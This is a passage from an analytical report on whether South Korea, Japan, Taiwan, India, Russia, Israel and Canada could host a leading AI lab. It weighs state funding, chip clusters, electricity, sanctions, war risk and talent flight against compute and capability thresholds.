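Nvidia can't ship its best chips without the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. In principle, South Korea could trade memory for earlier access to those chips. Samsung reportedly plans a cluster of more than 50,000 Nvidia chips, and SK Telecom has announced a two-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin systems that use SK Hynix memory.

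The terms may favour Nvidia, however. The announcement about SK Telecom's site contains no promise of a specific number of chips or of priority in getting them. Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has probably secured large volumes of SK Hynix memory for 2027 at a good price. If so, SK Hynix's shareholders are helping to pay for the country's access to chips. Demanding better terms would be risky. If both companies withheld memory, they would lose their best customer and give Micron, their American rival, a chance to win it. They would also start a quarrel with the United States, which guarantees South Korea's defence.

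The memory makers help more through the taxes they pay. Stan reports that the 2027 budget creates a fund of 162.3 trillion won (about $120 billion), mostly from extra tax revenue from the chip boom. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The fund has to pay for regional development, education and young people as well as new industries, but few governments have that much money to allocate. Memory prices have always gone through booms and slumps, though, and a slump could cut the revenue just as training runs get more expensive.

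Electricity and buildings could also arrive in time. A June 2026 plan, worth $880 billion according to *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026), covers chip plants, robots and 18.4 gigawatts of data centres. The companies involved want 8.4 gigawatts running by 2029. Kan and colleagues, who have found active sites for about half of that, think the schedule is achievable. But the Carnegie Endowment estimates 40 months for a much smaller Korean data centre, which suggests the schedule is too short, since a site approved in June 2026 would open in October 2029. Much of the capacity will probably go to OpenAI or Anthropic anyway. South Korea's own AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are well behind Nvidia, so a Korean lab would still use American chips.

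A leading lab in South Korea would most likely come from the frontier project. The ministry would have to pick a team that has shown it can train a strong model, and then keep funding it after the first cluster is out of date. SK or Samsung could help a great deal by reserving part of a new data centre for that team.

### Japan's money and where it goes

Several Japanese organisations train models from scratch. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, has built one with about 460 billion parameters. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also designs AI chips, trained PLaMo, a 100-billion-parameter model, on about two trillion tokens in 2024. In October 2025 NTT, the former telephone monopoly, released tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single chip. Japan passes the hundredfold test because of a model trained by the National Institute of Informatics, but that pass also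 expires this month.

Most of these developers sell models that handle Japanese well and cost little to run, with the assurance that confidential data stays in the country, rather than competing at the frontier. That is a sensible business, but it gives them little reason to pay for a very large training run.

Sakana AI is Japan's best-known AI start-up. Former Google researchers founded it in Tokyo in 2023, including Llion Jones, who helped to invent the Transformer. Investors valued it at about $2.6 billion in November 2025. Sakana made its name by combining existing open-weight models and automating parts of scientific research, an approach it chose partly because it requires little computing power. Combining other labs' models doesn't qualify it as a leading lab under a compute test, however good the results.

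The Japanese government has subsidised computing for the country's AI developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much bigger plan, worth about ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) over five years, to help a new company build a domestic model with a trillion parameters. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were to supply many of its engineers, and one of the main uses would be controlling robots. Japan makes a large share of the world's industrial robots, so its companies have data for this that American labs lack. As a language model, though, it would start behind competitors such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which already has 2.8 trillion parameters. The funding would also average only about $1.3 billion a year, compared with South Korea's $3.5 billion for 2027.

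SoftBank could change this by itself, but most of its AI money goes to the United States. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, ten times what the Japanese state plans to spend on a national model. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia in 2025, partly to pay for this. The investment is for roughly 13 per cent of OpenAI, which doesn't make OpenAI Japanese under any rule for assigning labs to countries. SoftBank is also a founding partner in Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project.

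SoftBank does spend some of its money in Japan. It is turning part of an old Sharp display factory near Osaka into a data centre and building another in Hokkaido. By July 2025 it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in Japan, equivalent to perhaps 15,000 H100s. If it used them all for one training run, it could reach today's public cut-off for the tenfold test in about four months. Japan's absence from that list is therefore due more to choice than to a lack of hardware. SoftBank also has a joint venture that sells OpenAI's products to Japanese companies, and a strong Japanese model would compete with those products.

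Japan is spending more on making chips than on training models. Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and others set up in 2022, has a plant in Hokkaido and wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre logic chips in 2027, about two years after TSMC began. The government plans to have given it about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) by then. Even if Rapidus succeeds, Japan will still need a competitive AI chip design and a supplier of high-bandwidth memory. Preferred Networks hopes to have its chips made there, which would be a start. The plant could matter a lot by 2045, especially if Taiwan's plants became unavailable, but it won't help Japanese labs much in the next five years.

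Japan's most likely route to a leading lab is therefore for SoftBank to change its mind and build one. A long cut-off from American models is a more plausible cause than a heavy loss on OpenAI, which might make SoftBank more cautious about AI in general. During a cut-off, Japanese companies would need a domestic supplier, and SoftBank already has the chips, the data centres and a team that has trained large models.

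### Why Taiwan makes the chips but has no leading lab

TSMC built its business on a promise never to compete with its customers, which is why competing companies such as Nvidia and Google trust it with their designs. If TSMC opened an AI lab, it would compete directly with Google and also with Nvidia's customers. Foxconn and other Taiwanese companies that assemble AI servers would have much the same conflict with their customers.

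Taiwan could afford a leading AI lab. In January 2026 TSMC said it would invest $52 billion to $56 billion over the year, slightly more than OpenAI committed to computing. But TSMC has earned excellent returns on chip plants for decades, and a lab might earn nothing. The best engineers also favor chips, because jobs in the industry pay well and are much safer than working at a start-up. Some of those who prefer AI models have left. Kai-Fu Lee, who was born in Taiwan, started 01.AI in Beijing. Taiwan also has only 23 million people, so a lab there would have to find most of its customers abroad.

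Taiwan has instead built adapted models. The government started TAIDE in 2023 to build a model that writes traditional Chinese and reflects Taiwanese usage and institutions, because officials worried about relying on models from the mainland. Its budget was only a few million dollars. The first versions were based on Meta's Llama and a later one on Google's Gemma. Foxconn's FoxBrain, from March 2025, is also a version of Llama. Foxconn trained it on 120 H100s in about four weeks, using at most 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of today's public cut-off for the hundredfold test. MediaTek, a chip designer, has adapted open-weight models too.

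This approach has a weakness specific to Taiwan. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and Taiwan's government bars its agencies from using DeepSeek for security reasons. Developers who want government customers have to start from American open-weight models, which are usually weaker. If American companies stopped publishing them, Taiwan would have a stronger reason than most countries to train its own.

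Taiwan has enough chips for a modest attempt. The national computing centre's newest supercomputer has over 1,700 of Nvidia's H200s and two racks of newer chips, together equal to about 2,000 H100s. It could reach the public hundredfold cut-off in less than three months. Foxconn and Nvidia have planned a 27-megawatt cluster, which would hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents at the density of OpenAI's Abilene site. The cabinet proposed about NT$30 billion ($1 billion) for AI in 2026, but spread it over many projects, including robotics and silicon photonics.

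### Electricity, blockade and war

A full-sized lab would have trouble finding power in Taiwan. The island imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and shut its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity. Since 2024 the state power company has refused to supply new data centres of more than five megawatts in the north, where most of the technology industry is. A cluster that could pass the tenfold test on public figures needs about eight megawatts. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would use about 6 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, and chipmakers will want most of any new supply.

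A Chinese blockade would make this much worse within days. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, and the island keeps only about eleven days' supply. The government would have to ration power, and it would supply hospitals, the army and the chip plants before a training run. China could also cut the undersea cables that connect a lab to its customers. A war could destroy the data centres, and if China took the island, any surviving lab would count as Chinese.

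Even an unlikely war over Taiwan affects investment decisions now. An investor with $10 billion of chips can put them in Japan or Arizona instead, and Taiwanese companies are investing heavily in the United States. One reason for China to hold back is that, by Epoch AI's estimate, it is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies as the United States. But a lower risk of war in any one year isn't enough for a lab, because its backers need to feel safe for a decade or more.

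A Taiwanese lab could reduce the danger by training its models abroad and keeping copies there. If it also moved its headquarters, it would no longer count as Taiwanese. Taiwan is most likely to gain a leading lab if it reaches a lasting settlement with China, or if Foxconn or TSMC decides to fund one even if their customers object, but neither looks close.

### Which of the three is nearest

The table compares the three countries on the same inputs. The electricity row shows how much of each country's supply a lab with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would use.

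| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money | $3.5 billion in 2027 for one frontier project | About $6.5 billion over five years for one model | About $1 billion proposed in 2026 for all AI projects |
| Largest cluster a local developer might use (H100-equivalents) | 40,000–90,000, planned for 2027 | About 15,000 at SoftBank in mid-2025 | About 30,000, planned by Foxconn |
| Private backing | Must match the state's money; large groups are building data centres | Very large, but mostly in OpenAI | Very large, but mostly in chip plants |
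| Teams that train from scratch | At least five | At least four | None at this scale |
| Share of national electricity | About 3% | About 2% | About 6% |
| Main obstacle | Paying for a bigger cluster every year or two | SoftBank's interest in OpenAI | Risk of war, and power |

Of the three, South Korea is closest to passing the capability test. Two Upstage models, Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4, had the highest scores on the Intelligence Index in August of any models from outside the United States and China, according to Kim (2026, *AAII*). Solar Pro 4 scored 42, so no Japanese or Taiwanese model on the index scored higher than that.

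South Korea is also the closest to meeting the tenfold compute test, because it plans to give one team enough chips. Based on the public figures, Japan could meet the test sooner, since SoftBank already has the hardware, but SoftBank would first have to decide to dedicate it to one team. Based on the likely true figures, none of the three countries has a cluster planned for a single lab that would be large enough by the end of 2027.

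## India and Russia

India and Russia both train many engineers but have little AI computing power. Indian companies can buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence but have bought few for training models, while Russian companies want the chips but can't legally get them. Even so, Russia's largest known training run used about seven times as much compute as India's.

### India's subsidised chips

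The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion at the time) over five years. Private companies install AI chips, and the state pays part of the price when start-ups and researchers rent them. The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 chips, of which 12,896 were H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The total has since passed 38,000. The subsidised price is about ₹65 (roughly 70 cents) an hour, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026).

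A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government will probably encourage the suppliers to rent chips to customers anywhere in the world. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. That is enough to run 38,000 chips for about ten days.

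Teams that build large models get more. In April 2025 the mission promised 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up. At the utilisation assumed for Grok 4, those chips could do about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some thirty times the compute used to train Sarvam's largest known model. Based on public figures, India could pass the hundredfold test by giving one team that many chips for six weeks. It hasn't done so, which suggests that a shortage of chips isn't the only obstacle.

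Sahdev thinks the mission spends too much on chips, which take over 40 per cent of its budget. He argues that the computing needed for any given level of ability gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. This is a good argument for a country that wants useful models, but a weaker one for a country that wants a leading lab, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than chips have become cheaper.

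### Models built in India

The mission supports 20 models from 12 start-ups. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam trains its current models from scratch in India, although its Sarvam-M of May 2025 was an adapted Mistral model. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, also trains its own models, but they are much smaller than Sarvam's. Soket has released a model called EKA-1, and ZenteiQ has released two models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Others, including Tech Mahindra, plan to release models within 12 to 15 months.

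An official quoted in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) said that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading ones, but didn't say how this was measured. On the ECI, 80 per cent of Claude Fable 5's score is 130, the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. So even if the claim is right, it could describe a model more than two years behind.

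Private money is scarce in India and goes mostly to one company. Sarvam raised $346 million of the $399 million invested in Indian-language AI start-ups in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). Most of Sarvam's money came from a $300 million round led by the software company HCLTech. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the round valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion and that the state may take a small stake in return for computing power. The $399 million total is about a tenth of what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier project in 2027.

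Sarvam has also decided to sell access to other developers' open-weight models, some of them Chinese. Critics asked why a company with subsidised chips should do this. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, instead blame the government for picking a few companies without building an industry around them. A start-up has to earn money, and few Indian customers need a home-grown model yet. The government may create some demand itself. Officials told Business Standard that it could ask critical departments to stop using foreign frontier models, probably starting with defence and aerospace.

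### Data centres for foreign models

Much larger sums are going into Indian data centres. Google plans to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft has promised to invest $17.5 billion in India by 2029. In February 2026 Reliance, the country's largest private company, said it would invest about $110 billion over seven years, some of it in a gigawatt-scale site at Jamnagar in Gujarat.

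Google and Microsoft will use their sites to serve customers, and the chips will stay under American control. Reliance could afford to build a lab. Its telecoms arm, Jio, supplies chips to the IndiaAI Mission and has hundreds of millions of subscribers. But Jio has given many of them free access to Google's Gemini, and Reliance has a joint venture with Meta to sell tools built on Llama. If Reliance built a lab, it would have to compete with its own partners, as SoftBank would in Japan.

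India has also lost most of the people who could run such a lab. About 5 per cent of the top AI researchers in MacroPolo's 2022 count took their first degree in India, and only a fifth of those had stayed, so roughly 1 per cent of the total worked there. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who co-invented the Transformer with others, both studied in India and then co-founded their AI company in San Francisco. Researchers like them will want a large computing cluster in India if they are to return.

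### What a lab would cost a richer India

The best argument for India is that its economy will be much bigger by 2045. Goldman Sachs economists projected in *The Path to 2075* (2022) that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2030, $13.2 trillion in 2040 and $22.2 trillion in 2050, all in 2021 dollars. Steady growth between 2040 and 2050 would put it at about $17 trillion in 2045.

The table compares this with the research computing of a lab that just passes the tenfold test, at the three rates of cost growth used earlier for training runs. It assumes that costs stop racing ahead in 2030 and then rise by 3 per cent a year, roughly in line with the world economy:

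share of GDP in 2045 = share in 2030 × (growth in cost ÷ growth in GDP)

| Yearly growth in cost until 2030 | Research computing in 2030 | Share of India's GDP in 2030 | Share in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | $104–260 billion | 1.6–3.9% | 0.9–2.4% |
| 2.4× | $16–39 billion | 0.2–0.6% | 0.1–0.4% |
| 1.7× | $2.8–7 billion | 0.04–0.1% | 0.03–0.06% |

The shares are slightly too high, because a 2021 dollar bought more than today's. For comparison, India spends only about 0.6 per cent of its GDP on all research, public and private.

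Fifteen years of fast growth would cut the burden by about 40 per cent, but the difference between the rows is far larger. Whether India can afford a leading lab in 2045 therefore depends more on how much the American labs spend over the next four years than on how fast India grows afterwards. At the middle rate, a determined government or a company like Reliance could pay. At the highest rate, a lab would take up a larger share of India's bigger economy than all of the country's research does today.

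### The case for using AI instead

Many Indians in the industry think the country should focus on applications. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has said India should aim to be the world's capital of AI use and leave the largest models to Silicon Valley. Even Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's founders, expects India to lead in adoption and scale, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026).

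India has done something similar before. Its digital identity and payments systems quickly reached hundreds of millions of people without India needing to make the phones or the chips. A Council on Foreign Relations article cites an Ipsos survey in which people in emerging economies were the most hopeful about AI's effect on their economy. But the article also notes that people in richer countries use generative AI more so far, so India's lead in adoption is still a forecast.

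The argument is weakest for the software-services industry, which employs more than five million people, mostly to do work that AI agents increasingly do. Indian companies will have to use AI to survive, and a supplier that cut them off or raised its prices could do a lot of damage. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other founder, argued for domestic models, computing and talent in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), four days after the American order on Fable and Mythos. But a modest lab and good data centres would give India some protection without the expense of a leading lab.

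India is also spending on chipmaking. In July the cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme worth ₹1.27 lakh crore (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), twelve times the AI mission's budget. India's first large logic plant, which Tata is building in Gujarat, will make chips several generations too old for AI training, so domestic chipmaking won't end Indian labs' reliance on Nvidia for a long time.

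To pass the tenfold test, India would need one buyer to give a single team tens of thousands of chips and keep replacing them. xAI and Mistral passed within a year and a half of their founding, so the money could come as late as the early 2040s and still be in time. Gathering experienced people takes longer, so India would probably need a serious team at work by the mid-2030s.

### Sber's GigaChat 4

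Russia already has a team that trains large models at Sber, a state-controlled bank, which released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. The model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion for each token. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, gives the planned pre-training as 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2 per cent below the public cut-off for the hundredfold test. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty about the size of Grok 4's run, and further training may have taken GigaChat 4 above the cut-off. Russia may have regained a leading lab on public figures, but on the likely true figures its compute is a tenth of what the test requires.

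Sber developed the model itself. Business Report's *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (2025) describes two earlier GigaChat models as trained from scratch, and this time Sber published the base model and intermediate stages of training along with the finished weights. It also borrowed methods where it could, such as DeepSeek's published method for handling long texts. Experts quoted in Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) put the cost of development at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or $49 million to $73 million. Renting H100s for the final run would cost about $8 million at $2 an hour, so the estimate is high enough to cover a normal amount of experimenting as well.

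GigaChat 4 is good at programming. It solved 80.9 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the same score Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got a year earlier. In Sber's comparison, it also beat DeepSeek 4.1 by 71 per cent to 62 on a test of command-line work. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it got 24 per cent to DeepSeek's 43. Grok 4, without outside tools, scored about the same as GigaChat in July 2025, sixteen months earlier. GigaChat's exam score is probably the better guide to its general ability, since programming is easier to train for.

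Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI work, said in October that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). A twelve-month lag would put Russia right at the limit of the capability test. His estimate is probably a little generous, since the best Chinese models were themselves more than six months behind the American ones by then. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, blames a shortage of computing power, saying that Chinese labs have more and can run many more experiments in parallel (Computerra, 2026, *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем*).

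### How Yandex fell behind

Forecasters were watching Yandex, Russia's main search company, rather than Sber. In April 2023, Yandex needed about ten times more training compute to join the frontier labs listed on Manifold. It had trained YaLM 100B in 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips, and by the end of 2021 it had three supercomputers with nearly 3,800 A100s.

Sber, not Yandex, made the tenfold increase in training compute. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the predecessor of GigaChat 4, used 28 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which works out to almost exactly ten times YaLM's compute. By then, the largest known training run had grown 24-fold since GPT-4, so a tenfold increase was no longer enough.

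Yandex split in two after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its parent company was Dutch and listed in New York, which made both Western investors and the Kremlin uncomfortable after the invasion. In July 2024 the parent finished selling the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5 billion. It kept a data centre in Finland, several smaller businesses and over a thousand staff, many of them engineers who had left Russia, and renamed itself Nebius. Nebius can buy Nvidia's chips freely, and in September 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply computing to Microsoft. Engineers who might have helped make Yandex a leading lab now help run computing clusters for American labs.

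The Russian company Yandex still makes models, but it doesn't train all of them from scratch. It built YandexGPT 5 Pro, from February 2025, on the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and trained only the smaller Lite version from scratch. The Russian bank T-Bank also built its T-Pro model on Qwen. Yandex's browser, which includes its Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary, but the company has no known training run near the size of Sber's. In September, its head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with Gref that Russia was behind China and the US in AI, as BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* reports.

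### Chips and people under sanctions

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and TSMC stopped making chips for Russian designers. Russian factories can't replace those chips. According to Huxiu, they mass-produce chips at 90 to 180 nanometres, a level the leading chipmakers reached around the turn of the century.

Russia still gets chips through other countries. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers built for AI, worth about $300 million, in five months. Such a server normally holds eight top chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000. If these were all in one cluster, they would almost be enough for a run that passed the hundredfold test on the likely true figures. But the servers went to trading companies, and nobody outside Russia knows how many reached any single lab. Banks and shippers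 also risk American sanctions for helping, which makes the supply expensive and unreliable.

Russia also lost skilled workers. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year and not come back. Many kept working remotely for Russian employers at first. Russian universities still produce excellent mathematicians, and Sber has evidently kept enough of them to train a large model. Keeping them would be harder if Russia fell further behind and foreign labs could offer them a hundred times the computing power.

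The state is trying to give Russian developers a protected market. A new law puts domestic models under state control, and Moscow hopes to sell the approach abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). Церковный reports in *Шадаев* (2026) that Shadaev expects to register at least two "sovereign" models in spring 2027, which schools, hospitals and government offices should then prefer. Private companies, however, are rapidly adopting Chinese models, which cost less and can run on Russian servers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Sales abroad will also be difficult because American sanctions on Sber limit who can use GigaChat 4, as Faisal notes in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (2026).

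### Chinese chips or a military project

At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin told the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. Huawei could spare enough chips for a small cluster, but Russia would soon need many more. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, the hundredfold cut-off at the end of 2028 will be about 250 times the size of GigaChat 4's run. Meeting it would take about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output. To supply that many, China would first have to solve its own memory shortage and then be willing to equip a Russian competitor.

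A military project would have enough money. One per cent of Russia's defence budget is about 130 billion roubles, more than twenty times the highest cost estimate for GigaChat 4. The army could take over the civilian companies' chips and order their engineers to stay, but it would still have to get new chips from the same sources as Sber. The war in Ukraine has also given it more use for small models that fit on a drone than for a large one in a data centre. If such a lab existed, Moscow would probably keep it secret, and forecasters might never learn that Russia had passed.

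Russia's prospects would improve fastest if a peace settlement let Nvidia sell there again. Russia has cheap gas and a working team, and if sales resumed before about 2030, Sber could try to catch up using engineers who already know how to train a large model. After another decade of sanctions, it might also have to rebuild the team. Until sales resume, Russia's best chance is to pass the capability test by improving a Chinese open-weight model. Yandex has already improved one on a smaller scale.

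## Israel, Canada and Australia

Engineers in Israel, Canada and Australia can get better chips without leaving home, unlike those in Russia, but many still work for American companies or sell their start-ups to them. Israel and Canada have each had a lab that passed the hundredfold test. Australia never has, though it is attracting many data centres.

### How AI21 Labs gave up selling models

Amnon Shashua, founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started AI21 Labs in 2017 with Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen. In May 2026 the company stopped selling standalone models and cut its staff from about 180 to 70, according to Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. It now concentrates on Maestro, a product for improving AI agents. The last AI21 model that almost certainly passed the hundredfold test came out in August 2024, so Israel's pass expired in August 2026.

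AI21 had trouble raising as much money as its competitors. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* reports that Nvidia and Google agreed to join a $300 million round that was never completed. OpenAI spent that much on research computing in about three weeks of 2024. Calcalist, an Israeli financial daily, notes that AI21's rivals had found partners among the big chip and cloud companies while AI21 struggled to. AI21 replied that it was building specialised, more reliable systems instead of one model for everything. That may have been a good business plan, but it wouldn't have kept the company near the frontier.

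The founders then tried to sell AI21. Nvidia discussed a price of $2 billion to $3 billion, and Calcalist thought Nvidia mainly wanted the researchers. Those talks failed, as did later talks with Nebius, Yandex's former parent. Shashua has since decided to leave the company, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*.

Other Israeli companies train models, but not large language models. Lightricks and Decart work on video, and Dicta adapts open-weight models to Hebrew. Founders also tend to sell early. Nebius bought the ten-month-old Inferize, which helps customers launch large models faster, for an estimated $100 million to $130 million (Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026)). Few start-ups that sell at that age will need their own large cluster.

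### Whether Safe Superintelligence is Israeli

The best-funded lab with a base in Israel is Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has raised $7 billion and has over 50 staff in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue, product or published research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).

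About $5 billion of the money came from Nvidia in July 2026. 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that SSI will also get Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and expects its computing power to grow about tenfold. At the price South Korea has budgeted, $5 billion would buy some 17,000 of these chips, equivalent to roughly 70,000 to 150,000 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run about the size of Grok 4's in five and a half months. A run that size would easily pass the tenfold test based on today's public figures. It would probably still pass the hundredfold test at the end of 2027 based on the likely true figures.

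The quality of SSI's models is unknown. In August one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said the company's first model would come out within days, but no public launch seems to have followed. Globes describes speculation that the model can update its own weights as it reads, which today's models can't do after training. If that works, a small lab could compete with much larger ones, at least until those labs copied the method.

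If SSI does become a leading lab, its nationality will depend on the rule used. By headquarters it is American, since its main office is in Palo Alto and it called itself an American company at launch. Ownership also suggests it is American, since its investors include Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, although Israeli firms such as OurCrowd have also invested. A rule based on chip location would probably give the same result, because until this year SSI mostly used Google's chips, and most of Google's data centres are in the United States. Only the staff rule favours Israel, and even that is unclear, because Sutskever grew up in Israel but did his doctorate in Toronto, which gives Canada some claim to him as well.

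A forecaster who is certain that SSI will succeed could therefore still answer no to the question about Israel. Under the usual rule, SSI would count for Israel only if it moved its headquarters to Tel Aviv, which it has little reason to do while its money and chips come from America. An American order like the one in June, which also covered foreign employees, would force SSI to choose between its two offices. It would more likely bring the Israeli researchers to California than move the company to Israel.

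### Nvidia, the national supercomputer and war

Nvidia's biggest base outside the United States is in Israel. In 2020 it bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment links AI chips into clusters, for about $7 billion. Nvidia now plans a campus near Haifa for some 10,000 people, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls Israel the company's "second home" (QOSHE's *Nvidia in advanced talks to buy Israel’s AI21 Labs* (2025)). It also built a research supercomputer in Israel, Israel-1, with 2,048 H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the same number of slightly weaker chips.

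As a result, Israel has engineers who understand large clusters better than almost anyone outside the United States and China. But they work for Nvidia, which isn't trying to compete with its customers in building frontier models. Nvidia also pays well, and an Israeli lab would have to hire them away.

The state has also paid for some computing. In 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority chose Nebius to build a national supercomputer and offered about 160 million shekels ($45 million) towards its cost of about 500 million shekels. Nebius opened its Israeli site that autumn with around 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 9,000 H100s. If one team had all of them for six months, it could reach the public cut-off for the tenfold test. But the state aims to give many start-ups and researchers cheap access to a few chips each, and since AI21's retreat there has been no obvious team to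 use them all.

War has made it harder to keep such a team together. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army called up an estimated 15 per cent of the technology workforce. About 8,300 technology workers, or some 2 per cent of the total, left the country for a long period between then and July 2024, according to the Innovation Authority. In June 2025 an Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute, one of Israel's best research centres, and wrecked dozens of laboratories. Investors haven't given up on the country. Google agreed to buy the Israeli security company Wiz for $32 billion during the war. But investors have more reason to worry about data centres than about software companies, whose staff can work from anywhere.

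### Does a bomb show that a state could build a lab?

The 2023 list's case for Israel rests on the country's success in building nuclear weapons. Israel was small and poor in the 1950s and couldn't make the main equipment itself, so France supplied the reactor at Dimona and Norway the heavy water. The government kept the programme going in secret, against American objections, and probably had a usable weapon by 1967. A leading AI lab would be similar in that it would also depend on foreign equipment and a few hundred very good scientists.

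The main difference is that a bomb stays useful when another country builds a better one, so Israel could stop once it had enough, while a lab that stopped would soon drop out of the leading group. The costs also differ. Historians put the cost of the reactor at about $80 million, a little under $1 billion in today's money, and the rest of the programme cost more. At the middle rate of cost growth, a lab that just passed the tenfold test in 2030 would spend $16 billion to $39 billion a year on research computing. Israel's defence budget was about $46 billion in 2024. Passing the hundredfold test would cost a tenth as much as passing the tenfold test, which a determined Israeli government could pay.

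The other nuclear states don't support the argument much either. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs with far weaker economies than Israel's, and nobody expects either to have a leading lab. Switzerland has no bomb but passes the hundredfold test. The United States, China and France have both bombs and labs, but their size and wealth explain the labs better than the bombs do.

Israel's nuclear weapons show that it will spend heavily and secretly on something it considers essential to its survival. The closest AI equivalent is in the army. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence branch, was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, with help from reservists who worked at American technology companies. Such a model depends more on unusual data than on size. The army would want its own frontier model only if it could no longer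 buy access to American ones, and at present American companies are keen to sell.

### Why Canada has only one large-model company

Canada paid for research on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest. Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, Yoshua Bengio built a large group in Montreal, and in 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, began to fund a network of researchers working on the subject. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two gaming chips. The result started the present boom in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

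Within months, the three sold their new company to Google for $44 million. Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind later opened research offices in Canadian cities, so graduates could get well-paid jobs in Toronto or Montreal without starting a company. In 2017 the federal government published the world's first national AI strategy and gave C$125 million to professors and three research institutes. The strategy helped universities, but companies still had to find their own customers and chips, and American companies had far more of both.

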